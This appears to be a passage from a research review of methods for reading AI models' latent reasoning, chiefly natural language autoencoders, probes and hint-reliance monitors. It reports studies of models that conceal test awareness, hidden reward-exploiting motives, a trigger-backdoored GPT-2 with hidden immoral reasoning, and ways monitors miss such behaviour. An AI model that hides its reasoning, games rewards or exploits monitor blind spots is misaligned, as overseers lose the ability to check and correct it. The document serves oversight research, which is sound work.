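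Researchers report the quality of the reconstructions as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average of all the vectors. If the vectors have an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄, and the NLA's average error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Anthropic's NLAs typically reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

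FVE measures how close a reconstruction is to the original vector, not how much the differences matter, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that the text contains 70% of the model's reasoning. In the problem about John's books, replacing 1200 with 1000 might change the vector very little, so an explanation could get the number wrong and still score well.

### What the reconstruction test adds

Researchers could already get text out of hidden vectors. Patchscopes inserts a vector into a prompt and has an ordinary model continue the text. LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about a vector, using examples where the answer is known from the text that produced the vector. Activation oracles add a training stage in which the model learns to recover the surrounding text from a vector.

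The trained question-answerers need examples with known answers, which limits what they can learn. They can also guess an answer from the question itself, such as when a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian. An NLA receives no question, and it can train on vectors whose contents nobody knows because the reconstruction error provides a score for any vector.

### Suspicions that Claude didn't write down

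Anthropic used NLAs to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests without mentioning it. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In a transcript where the model did not blackmail him and wrote nothing about being tested, the NLA's explanation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

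To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated explanations at 50 random tokens in each of the model's transcripts. A separate model judged whether each explanation referred to a test. They counted a transcript as test-aware if at least one of its explanations did. Two of the researchers checked 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary published with the paper, reports that this method found awareness of being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions in coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% for real conversations with users. The rate was above 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model's written text contained no sign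 of awareness.

Nobody knows what the model suspected, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. The measured rate rose when they shifted the model's hidden states towards a representation of being tested, and fell when they shifted them away from it. When they rewrote prompts from eleven evaluations to look more like real requests, the rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several changes were small enough to be chance.

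These checks make it likely that the method detects something about test awareness when researchers compare groups of transcripts, but the percentages depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens and one positive judgement. Some positive explanations also describe a task only as having the SWE-bench format, which a model could recognise without suspecting that anyone is watching its behaviour.

The blackmail test offers a more direct check, because the model sometimes wrote down its suspicion. The NLA explanations showed this suspicion less often than the written text did. Sampling only 50 tokens from a response of several thousand explains part of the gap, but explanations at tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it either. An overseer therefore can't treat the absence of suspicion in the explanations as evidence that the model suspected nothing.

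### Finding a planted motive

In another experiment, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive, so they knew the right answer. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The preferences included adding chocolate to recipes and not telling people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences while hiding the reason.

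An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. It succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned that its odd behaviours exploited errors in reward models. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without one succeeded in under 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's explanations across the response, and found one that linked the behaviour to known reward-model biases.

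That is a real improvement, but the agents with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time, and the NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. When the agents could search the part of the training data that contained the fictional study, searching worked well on its own, and adding the NLA didn't improve the results.

The verbaliser also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained knowledge of the fictional study. It may have drawn on that knowledge when given a vector about chocolate, even if the vector held nothing about reward models. This might not matter to an auditor looking for hidden knowledge, because the knowledge came from the target model, but it would matter to an overseer who wanted to know what the model was using at that moment.

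The result depended on the layer. The successful NLA read vectors from a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a representation of reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often described individual preferences but didn't mention reward models. Researchers investigating an unfamiliar motive wouldn't know in advance which layer to read.

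Bazzani and Mossing found a similar problem in versions of Qwen3-8B that other researchers had trained to keep a word secret. For six of the words, including "snow" and "ship", their standard NLA revealed the secret more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, the layer it was trained on. They then built an NLA that reads 28 layers at once. It recovered those words better and at least roughly matched the standard version on their other tests.

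### Editing the explanation

Because the reconstructor turns text into vectors, researchers can edit an explanation and test whether the change affects the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's explanation already mentioned a rabbit, and the model's second line ended with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the explanation, then ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two outputs gives a direction, Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original, which they added to the model's own vector:

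h_new = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the size of the change. When α was 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines made little sense.

A vector built from the word "mouse" might make the model more likely to write "mouse", regardless of what it had planned. A second experiment avoided this problem. The model's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and added the resulting direction at a single token in the instructions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. Since the edit didn't name any number, it probably changed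 how the model represented the reward. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

In a separate study of open models, which serves as a useful control, researchers asked Gemma 3 to answer mathematics problems without writing any working. One problem asked for the smallest n for which 2^n − 1 and 2^n + 1 are both composite. The right answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The NLA's explanation mentioned Carmichael numbers, a special kind of composite number of which 561 is the smallest. When the researchers edited the mistake out of the explanation and applied the resulting difference to Gemma's hidden state, it answered 6.

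A corrected answer doesn't show that the explanation had identified the mistake, because often any disturbance was enough to change the answer. The researchers then tried the same kind of edit on 65 problems that seemed suitable for it. Edits based on a problem's own explanation corrected 11 of them, and edits borrowed from a different problem corrected 10.

### Invented details

NLA explanations regularly contain false statements about the text the target model was reading. In the carrot example, one explanation quoted "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which wasn't in the prompt. Broad claims are true more often than specific ones. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about other details. False details were usually related to the text's subject, such as the title of a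 real historical chronicle that the text never cited.

NLAs for open models do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four that Anthropic released and found that 76% to 93% of their claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. The count includes anything the text neither states nor implies, so some unsupported claims may be fair descriptions of what the model predicted would come next. But others are plainly wrong. When a text gave a musician's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, an NLA that Lek and colleagues trained themselves produced "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell" in a single explanation.

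A judge who saw only one of these explanations could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. So an explanation can help a reader guess what a passage is about even when most of its individual claims are wrong.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading explanations for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens, because such claims are more often true. They also treat explanations as leads to check by other means. For example, when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the explanations referred to Russian long before the reply began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

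Errors about the source text are easy to catch because the text is available, but the claims an overseer would care about most, such as that the model is trying to mislead a grader, can't be checked against the text.

### False explanations that reconstruct well

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, despite the hope that training would remove them because they don't help the reconstructor. They did find some support for that hope, since deleting a true claim from an explanation increased the reconstruction error more, on average, than deleting a false one. In the three open models that Lek and colleagues trained, explanations contained more unsupported claims and more writing faults as the FVE rose.

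A robustness study tested how much the explanations depend on the warm start. The researchers trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B after altering the summaries that Claude wrote for that stage. In one version, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". Reinforcement learning removed the sentence in fewer than 100 rounds, presumably because a constant sentence takes up space without helping the reconstructor. In another version, Claude expressed a love of Carthage throughout each summary. After 200 rounds, only 0.6% of explanations still mentioned Carthage.

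In the most revealing version, Claude wrote summaries that were false but related to the text. A judge then scored how many of each NLA's claims were true of the text:

| Summaries in the warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

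The second NLA reconstructed vectors almost as well as the first, though more than 99% of its claims were false. So a high FVE is very weak evidence that an explanation is true. The study used one small model and a fifth of the usual training documents. Anthropic's larger NLAs make far more true claims, but the reconstruction test itself does not explain that difference.

Part of the explanation is that a few correct words account for most of the reconstruction accuracy. NLA explanations usually end with a paragraph about the latest token, and even the deliberately false summaries tended to quote that token correctly. An NLA that learned to write only this last paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67. False claims can also help if they vary consistently with the text. If the verbaliser always wrote "Portuguese fishing villages" for passages about Latin American textiles, the reconstructor could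 learn what the phrase stood for.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes this as the difference between sufficiency and faithfulness. A sufficient explanation gives the reconstructor enough information to find the right vector, while a faithful one is also correct about what the vector does in the model. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a case where the reconstruction depended on a phrase that was literally false.

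*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether one released NLA's reconstructor could be used to distinguish correct explanations from false ones. The reconstructor scored the correct explanation higher than explanations of vectors from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was a fluent copy with one added falsehood, it scored the original higher only 60.2% of the time in 35 comparisons, which is within the range chance could produce.

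This test assumes that the original explanation is true, which is doubtful when NLA explanations contain so many invented details, and the sample is small. Still, the result matches the others. An NLA's text can reliably identify the vector it came from without showing whether a particular sentence is right. This doesn't seem to be due to a private code in the wording. When another model rewrote the explanations in different words, the reconstructions moved only 2.1% of the way towards a different vector's explanation. Anthropic's NLAs also lost little accuracy when researchers paraphrased their explanations or translated them into French.

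The objective can even fail to reward a true statement. Lek and colleagues show that if μ is the average of all the vectors that fit an explanation, the best achievable error is 2 − 2‖μ‖. Suppose a vector is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The word "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but left and right average to zero, just as all four do. The best error is 2 with or without the word, so including it earns the verbaliser no reward. In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor cleans up a noisy copy of the vector with the explanation's help, which rewards such partial information. Flow-NLA slowed the growth of unsupported claims in three models but didn't stop it.

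Rewarding truth directly has also had some success. Bazzani and Mossing used a judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones. The explanations became vague when they did this throughout training, but limiting it to 50 rounds at the end substantially raised the share of correct claims. The only clear loss was that the NLA became worse at picking up concepts the researchers had planted. However, the judge could check only claims about the text, so the reward didn't directly train the verbaliser to be accurate about the model's own reasoning.

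### Reading a hidden calculation

The most relevant test for reading latent reasoning is whether an NLA can recover a calculation that a model does without writing it down. The study that corrected Gemma's answer of 561 was designed to test this. It used NLAs for three open models to read the last vector before each answer on about 900 problems from school mathematics competitions. The results below are for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on the 123 easiest problems, of which each model got 45 right and 78 wrong.

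| Content of the explanation | Gemma, right | Gemma, wrong | Llama, right | Llama, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Makes clear which answer the model will give | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| Hints at reasoning that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Looks like a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

In a good case, the explanation included the formula for the number of diagonals in a polygon, n(n − 3)/2, and the correct answer for an octagon, 20. More often it contained a few relevant numbers among several irrelevant ones. When the models were wrong, the explanations almost never showed why.

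Even the good explanations may not come from the model's calculation. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to make up explanations from the problem statements, without seeing any vectors. The best of ten invented explanations let the reconstructor rebuild the vector as well as the verbaliser's real explanation did. A verbaliser that could infer the problem from the vector could therefore write a plausible solution and get the same reward.

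The NLAs were also poor at capturing the small differences that matter in arithmetic. In one problem, the researchers varied the price of a can of soup and asked how many cans a person could buy for a dollar. For all three NLAs, always guessing the average vector across these versions gave a smaller error than the NLA's reconstruction. Gemma's NLA responded to the changes in price, but its errors were larger than the differences it needed to describe. These models may do little hidden reasoning on such problems, so NLAs for stronger models might reveal more.

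More training doesn't necessarily improve the explanations. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether explanations named a plausible method for problems that Qwen3-8B solved without writing any steps. Scores rose in the first 100 rounds of training and then fell, even as the reconstructions kept improving. The extra rounds appear to replace information about the method with details that are more useful for reconstruction.

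They also tested whether the NLA's explanations reveal when a model relies on a hint. Qwen3-8B received 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. They collected 438 cases where the misleading square caused the model's mistake and 438 where the model made the same mistake without the square. A judge then used the NLA's explanations to try to tell the two kinds of case apart. Neither longer training nor any of the improvements to the NLA raised the judge's score. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a single vector may hold little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

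### Aiming an NLA at continuous thoughts or loops

No one appears to have published a study of an NLA trained on continuous thoughts or on the successive states of a looped model. The nearest example is *Cocoracle*, a small software project that trains GPT-2 to do arithmetic with Coconut's method, then fine-tunes the same model to answer questions about its own hidden states. The fine-tuned model is an activation oracle with no reconstruction test, and like SIM-CoT's decoder, it may calculate a number itself rather than read it from the hidden states.

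An overseer would first have to choose which vectors to read. An NLA that read only the continuous thoughts z_1, z_2 and so on would miss the vectors that the layers above compute at the same positions. In Render-of-Thought, the thoughts were interchangeable between problems, so any calculation at those positions must have happened in those layers. The overseer would want to read at least one middle layer at every thought as well, or use an NLA that takes in many layers at once.

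In a looped model, an NLA trained only on vectors from the final pass through the loop might decode those from earlier passes incorrectly, so its training data would need to include vectors from every pass.

The warm start is a harder problem. Claude wrote its summaries from the text before each token, but the only text before a continuous thought is the question and perhaps some earlier written steps. A summary of the question would teach the verbaliser to describe the question. Using the steps of a written solution instead would bring back SIM-CoT's bias towards the expected solution.

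A developer might try to avoid this by reusing an NLA from the latent reasoner's base model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that NLAs still work, with little loss of FVE, on lightly fine-tuned versions of their target model. Training a model to reason in continuous thoughts is probably a much larger change, since it teaches the model to use its hidden states as inputs.

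Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) may require too much computation for routine use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs generate about 500 tokens for each vector, using a verbaliser as large as the target model. Coconut replaced about 25 written tokens with six continuous thoughts on GSM8k. Translating all six would take about 3,000 tokens, or 120 times as many as writing out the solution. Even if an overseer translated only one problem in a hundred, the translations would average 30 tokens per problem, which would cancel the saving over written reasoning. With Bazzani and Mossing's limit of 150 tokens per explanation, six thoughts would still take 900 tokens.

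Loops multiply the amount of explanation in the same way. If a model makes eight trips through its loop, reading one vector per trip takes about 4,000 tokens of explanation for each token the model writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens at one vector per token. With eight vectors per token, the same total would cover 1,250 tokens. Training also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

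An overseer could save computation by reading only some positions, or by averaging several vectors and translating the result. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studies how to choose the positions. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging helps when the same content is present throughout a passage, as when a model makes up a result over several tokens, but hides content that appears at only one position. Consecutive thoughts or loops may each hold a different step, so an average could blur 1200 and 60 together.

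Continuous thoughts would at least allow a stricter test than those so far. The reconstructor outputs a vector, and a latent reasoner takes vectors as input, so researchers could replace z_1 with the version rebuilt from its explanation. If the model still answered 60, and answered 50 after they changed "1200" to "1000" in the text, the explanation would contain a number that the model used. They would also have to keep the original vectors from affecting later thoughts, and rule out that the model was computing its answer from the question without using z_1. Current NLAs may not be accurate enough for this. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced Opus 4.6's vector in the carrot poem with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation, instead of adding the difference, the rhyme didn't change. The same replacement worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier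 research had located the planning.

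## A monitoring test: written, latent and decoded reasoning compared

An overseer checking for one behavior, such as copying a user's guess, may not need a full translation of the model's hidden states. Ferreira and colleagues compared how well monitors detect this copying from written reasoning, decoded thoughts and hidden vectors.

### The same question with and without a hint

Each model answers every question twice, once as it stands and once with an added sentence in which the user suggests an answer. The model relied on the hint if the suggestion changed its answer to the suggested one:

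Y = 1 if a_hint ≠ a_plain and a_hint = h; otherwise Y = 0

Here h is the answer suggested in the hint, and a_plain and a_hint are the model's answers without and with the hint. In John's problem, where the user suggests 60, a model that answers 60 with the hint has relied on it if it answers 50 without the hint, but not if it answers 60 both times. The monitor receives only the version with the hint, so it has to estimate what the model would have answered without it.

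These tests use only correct hints, because wrong ones would make the monitor's job too easy. Without a hint, CODI and SIM-CoT seldom give a randomly chosen wrong answer (less than 1% of the time on GSM8K and less than 10% on ECQA), so a monitor could catch nearly every case of reliance on a wrong hint by checking whether the answer matches it. When the hint is correct, a match doesn't show whether the model copied the answer or worked it out.

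But when the hints are correct, a monitor could score well without detecting their influence. A model can rely on a correct hint only when it would otherwise have got the question wrong, so the monitor could instead recognise which questions are too hard for the model.

### The models and the monitors

All four models start from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. One answers directly and one writes out its steps. The other two are CODI, whose training does not specify what each thought should contain, and SIM-CoT, whose training requires a decoder to recover a written step from each thought. The table gives percentage accuracy. "Trained" refers to versions that Ferreira and colleagues trained further to use hints.

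| Model | GSM8K, no hint | GSM8K, hint | GSM8K, hint, trained | ECQA, no hint | ECQA, hint | ECQA, hint, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25.5 | 47.5 | 99.6 | 68.3 | 75.0 | 97.0 |
| Written reasoning | 61.9 | 58.7 | 98.6 | 62.9 | 86.4 | 95.5 |
| CODI | 55.5 | 30.7 | 94.5 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 96.3 |
| SIM-CoT | 56.1 | 29.5 | 93.4 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 98.8 |

Before the extra training, the two latent reasoners did much worse on GSM8K when the prompt included a hint giving the correct answer. They may have treated the number in the hint as part of the problem, since their training data had no such hints. On ECQA they mostly ignored the hint, while the model that writes its reasoning often followed it.

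The extra training produced enough cases of reliance on hints to test the monitors. It mixed ordinary questions with questions that included a hint, and lowered accuracy on questions without hints by at most 2.4 points. Ferreira and colleagues ran it three times for each model and saved versions during training, so they could test the monitors on models that relied on hints to different degrees.

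They compared three main kinds of monitor:

- **A prompted model.** Qwen3-14B receives the problem, the hint and the written reasoning, with instructions to look for errors or leaps that conveniently lead to the hinted answer. It has no training for the task, and Ferreira and colleagues used it only on the model that writes its steps.
- **A fine-tuned model.** This is a language model trained on labelled cases of reliance. It reads the question, the hint and whatever text is available. For the latent reasoners, this can be the answer alone, the answer with the ten likeliest tokens at each thought under the logit lens, or the answer with the text from SIM-CoT's decoder.
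- **A probe.** This small classifier, also trained on labelled cases, reads the model's hidden vectors at the answer tokens. At each of six layers, it gives every token a weight w_i and a value v_i, and adds up w_i × v_i. It then combines the totals from the six layers into one score.

Ferreira and colleagues measured detection with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case of reliance gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Suppose a monitor scores two cases of reliance at 0.9 and 0.6, and two cases without it at 0.7 and 0.2. The case of reliance scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect monitor gets 1.

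### What the monitors detected

Ferreira and colleagues trained the monitors on GSM8K and ECQA problems, then tested them on two unfamiliar datasets, SVAMP for mathematics and SIQA for questions about social situations. They give exact scores for the unfamiliar data and the change from the familiar data. Subtracting that change gives the GSM8K and ECQA columns below, though rounding may have moved some of those figures by 0.01.

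| Model | What the monitor reads | GSM8K | SVAMP | ECQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Direct answer | Hidden vectors | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | Steps and answer, prompted | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Written reasoning | Steps and answer, fine-tuned | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | Hidden vectors | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
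| CODI | Answer | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Logit lens and answer | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI | Hidden vectors | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | Logit lens and answer | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Decoder text and answer | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Hidden vectors | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

On GSM8K, the logit lens raises the fine-tuned monitor's score for both latent reasoners from 0.81 to 0.89, close to the 0.92 for written steps. SIM-CoT's decoder raises it only to 0.83, even though it prints whole equations, which are easier for a person to read than the logit lens output.

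On ECQA, the monitors do about as well with the answer alone as they do with the decoded text added. This isn't surprising, because the decoder keeps printing the same sentence about a vacation in a house. The logit lens is no better, and its most common tokens for CODI are "typically", "especially" and "generally". Written reasoning also scores poorly here, at 0.68.

The probe is the most consistent monitor. On GSM8K it scores 0.90 or 0.91 for all four models, so moving the reasoning into vectors has little effect on its score. On ECQA it is clearly the best monitor for three models. For SIM-CoT, however, it scores 0.78, about the same as the monitors that read text, which score between 0.77 and 0.80.

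The scores for the model that answers directly suggest some monitors are using the shortcut. This model has no intermediate reasoning, yet a monitor that reads only the question, hint and answer scores 0.87 on GSM8K. The model can solve only a quarter of the problems, and the monitor has probably learned which ones are too hard for it. The probe may also be detecting difficulty or the model's uncertainty instead of the hint's effect. Pairing problems of similar difficulty would help separate these explanations, but Ferreira and colleagues don't report such a test.

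The results on unfamiliar data are also mixed. In mathematics, most monitors' scores fall only slightly, with the largest drops among those that read decoded text. The score for SIM-CoT's logit lens drops from 0.89 to 0.79, perhaps because the lens's most common tokens change from numbers and symbols on GSM8K to "answer", "Answer" and "answers" on SVAMP.

On SIQA, the latent reasoners become much harder to monitor. The probe for SIM-CoT falls to 0.53, barely better than guessing, while a simple rule that flags every answer matching the hint scores 0.63. Testing that probe only on ECQA would not have revealed this weakness.

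### Why mathematics exposes the hint

A written solution to a mathematics problem leads to a particular answer. Suppose the model that writes its steps makes a mistake in John's problem and gets 3 × 400 = 1200, then 1200 × 20 = 24,000. If it then follows the user's hint and answers 60, its answer contradicts its last step. In one real example, the model calculates 16/20 × 100 = 80 and then answers 60.

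Ferreira and colleagues found that on GSM8K, the answer contradicted the last calculated step in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of other cases. On ECQA, they counted a mismatch when the reasoning never mentioned the chosen option, which happened in 26% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 7% of others. Everyday questions like ECQA's leave more room to argue plausibly for the hinted option. When asked what decision making on the way to work causes, for example, a model can write a sensible sentence supporting either "stress" or "pressure".

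They then created mismatches on ECQA by replacing the written reasoning with reasoning from a random question in every case of reliance. The monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82, which supports the explanation that the monitor depends on contradictions.

The same explanation may account for the weak results from SIM-CoT's decoder. In a problem about savings on ice cream and milk, the decoder printed 2 × 2 = 4 and then 4 × 0.5 = 2 five times, and the model answered 6. Both equations are correct steps, but the addition that gives 6 is missing. The last decoded step therefore doesn't match the answer, even if the model solved the problem properly. If this happens often, a mismatch in decoded text is much weaker evidence about reliance than one in written steps.

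A more capable model might also leave no contradiction as a clue. It could find steps that lead to the hinted number, so a reader would see a tidy solution. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of school mathematics, warns that a written trace can be necessary for the answer and still show the wrong derivation.

### Larger models that weren't trained to follow hints

Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one small base model, two latent methods and one kind of hint, and that they had trained the models to rely on the hint. That training may have made the reliance easier to detect than it would be in ordinary use.

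A study without this extra training also favours probes, though only for models that write their reasoning. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They repeated each question with a hint for each option in turn, so most of the hints were wrong. They attributed the hint to an expert, presented it as the model's own earlier answer, or placed it in a tag supposedly marking the correct choice.

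The researchers kept only cases where the model gave the hinted answer and its reasoning didn't mention the hint. The task was to tell whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint. A probe that read the hidden state at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model given the full written text. Before the model had written any reasoning, another probe predicted whether the hint would change the model's answer, and it did about as well as GPT-5 nano.

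The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they learned from thousands of labelled examples and the filter removed the cases easiest for a reader. But it shows that the hidden state can contain evidence of a hint's influence before the written argument begins.

A model can retain information about a hint without relying on it. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained another probe to identify which option the hint had suggested. At the end of the reasoning, the probe was right more than 86% of the time for two of the models, even when the model had rejected the suggestion. An overseer who treated that signal as evidence of reliance would raise many false alarms.

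How well the probe identified the hinted option also depended on where in the reasoning it was applied. Its accuracy was high at the start, near chance in the middle and higher again towards the end. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) therefore uses the pattern of a probe's predictions across the whole of the reasoning. It reports that written reasoning is unfaithful to the final output in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

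### Probing continuous thoughts for misaligned reasoning

When a model follows a hint, its answer changes. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, instead looked for misaligned reasoning in continuous thoughts when the answer seems harmless.

Ramjee built a dataset called MoralChain from 12,000 short stories about social situations. Each story has a moral and an immoral line of reasoning, with five steps written by GPT-4o. Ramjee trained GPT-2 on the dataset using Coconut's method, with two special tokens in the prompt as triggers. The "arming" trigger alone was paired with immoral reasoning but a moral answer. When the "release" trigger was added, the answer was immoral too.

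| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Moral answers in testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | 94.2% |
| Arming only | Immoral | 91.7% |
| Release only | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | 12.4% |

It is hard to tell an armed model from an ordinary one by its answers alone, so Ramjee trained a separate linear probe on each of the six continuous thoughts. The probes learned to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger, two cases in which the answers differ. Ramjee then tested the probes on prompts with only the arming trigger and prompts with no trigger, where the answers look alike.

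| Thought | z_1 | z_2 | z_3 | z_4 | z_5 | z_6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.951 | 0.922 | 0.874 | 0.803 | 0.724 | 0.651 |

The signal is strong in the first thought and then fades steadily. Ramjee interprets this as "plan then suppress", where the model begins with immoral reasoning and then moves towards a moral answer. If that is right, a monitor that read only the last thought would miss most of the evidence.

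A simpler explanation is that the probe detects the arming trigger itself. In both training and testing, only one group of prompts contains this trigger. The first thought comes straight after the prompt, so it could record the trigger's presence without containing an immoral plan. The release trigger is a partial control. On its own it barely moved the thoughts, so an extra token doesn't always change them much. But the model had learned to ignore the release trigger unless the arming trigger was also present. A better control would arm the model with ordinary wording that varies from prompt to prompt.

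It is also unclear whether the continuous thoughts cause the immoral answers, because when both triggers are present, the model can attend to them directly as it writes its answer. Swapping an armed model's thoughts into a prompt that has only the release trigger would test this, but Ramjee doesn't report doing so. The experiment shows that a probe can distinguish two conditions that produce similar answers. It is weaker evidence that a probe can recognise a harmful plan, especially one that nobody planted in the model.

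### Controls and uncertainty estimates

A probe usually returns a score whether or not the vectors contain anything relevant. In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) addressed this by testing their reader without the real vectors and letting it return several answers when it was uncertain.

The Calibrated Latent Reader is a small transformer with about 17 million parameters. It receives CODI's thoughts up to a given point, a question about them and some possible answers, but not the original mathematics problem. In one task, it predicts which of four options CODI will eventually give as its answer. In another, it judges whether a number appears in the reference solution. The table gives percentage accuracy for the GPT-2 version of CODI.

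| Reader | CODI's final answer | Number in the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No information from the thoughts | 35.9 | 49.8 |
| Linear probe | 53.4 | 50.1 |
| Small neural-network probe | 58.6 | 68.3 |
| Attention probe | 65.4 | 72.0 |
| Calibrated Latent Reader | 76.1 | 76.2 |
| Text decoder, 1.7 billion parameters | 76.8 | 76.3 |

For the top row, Wang and colleagues replaced the thoughts with zeros. That reader still picked the final answer 35.9% of the time, above the 25% expected by chance, because some options are more likely than others regardless of the problem. The 40-point difference between this reader and the full reader is therefore a better measure of what the thoughts contribute than the full reader's 76.1%. Shuffling thoughts between problems also removed the full reader's advantage.

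The text decoder in the bottom row is a language model trained to answer the same questions from the vectors. It is about as accurate as the Calibrated Latent Reader but uses 437 to 648 times as much computation. One query to the Calibrated Latent Reader takes slightly less computation than one of CODI's latent steps, so a developer could feasibly check every thought.

To express uncertainty, the reader uses a method called conformal prediction. Wang and colleagues set aside some problems where they knew the right response, and for each one calculated

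S = 1 − p(correct response)

They then sorted these scores and chose a cut-off that would include the correct response about 90% of the time. With n problems, the cut-off is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. For 250 problems, that is the 226th smallest. For a new problem, the reader returns every option whose score is at or below the cut-off.

For example, a cut-off of 0.8 keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If the reader gives 60 a probability of 0.70, 50 a probability of 0.22, and the other two options 0.05 and 0.03, it returns both 60 and 50. An overseer would know from the two answers that the thoughts didn't clearly indicate one.

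When Wang and colleagues aimed for 90% coverage, the returned set included CODI's actual answer 91.6% of the time and contained 1.49 options on average. The small neural-network probe averaged 2.16 options at similar coverage. The coverage guarantee holds on average for new problems of the same kind as those set aside. It doesn't extend to a change of subject, although coverage stayed within five percentage points of the target in all 32 tests of such changes.

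A further experiment supports the concern that probes may detect difficulty. Wang and colleagues used the reader to estimate how likely CODI was to answer correctly. Across different problems, the estimates predicted fairly well which ones CODI would solve, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.86. But when they slightly altered CODI's thoughts on the same problem, the estimates had a correlation of only about 0.1 with how often each version led to the right answer. A probe for hint reliance could have the same weakness.

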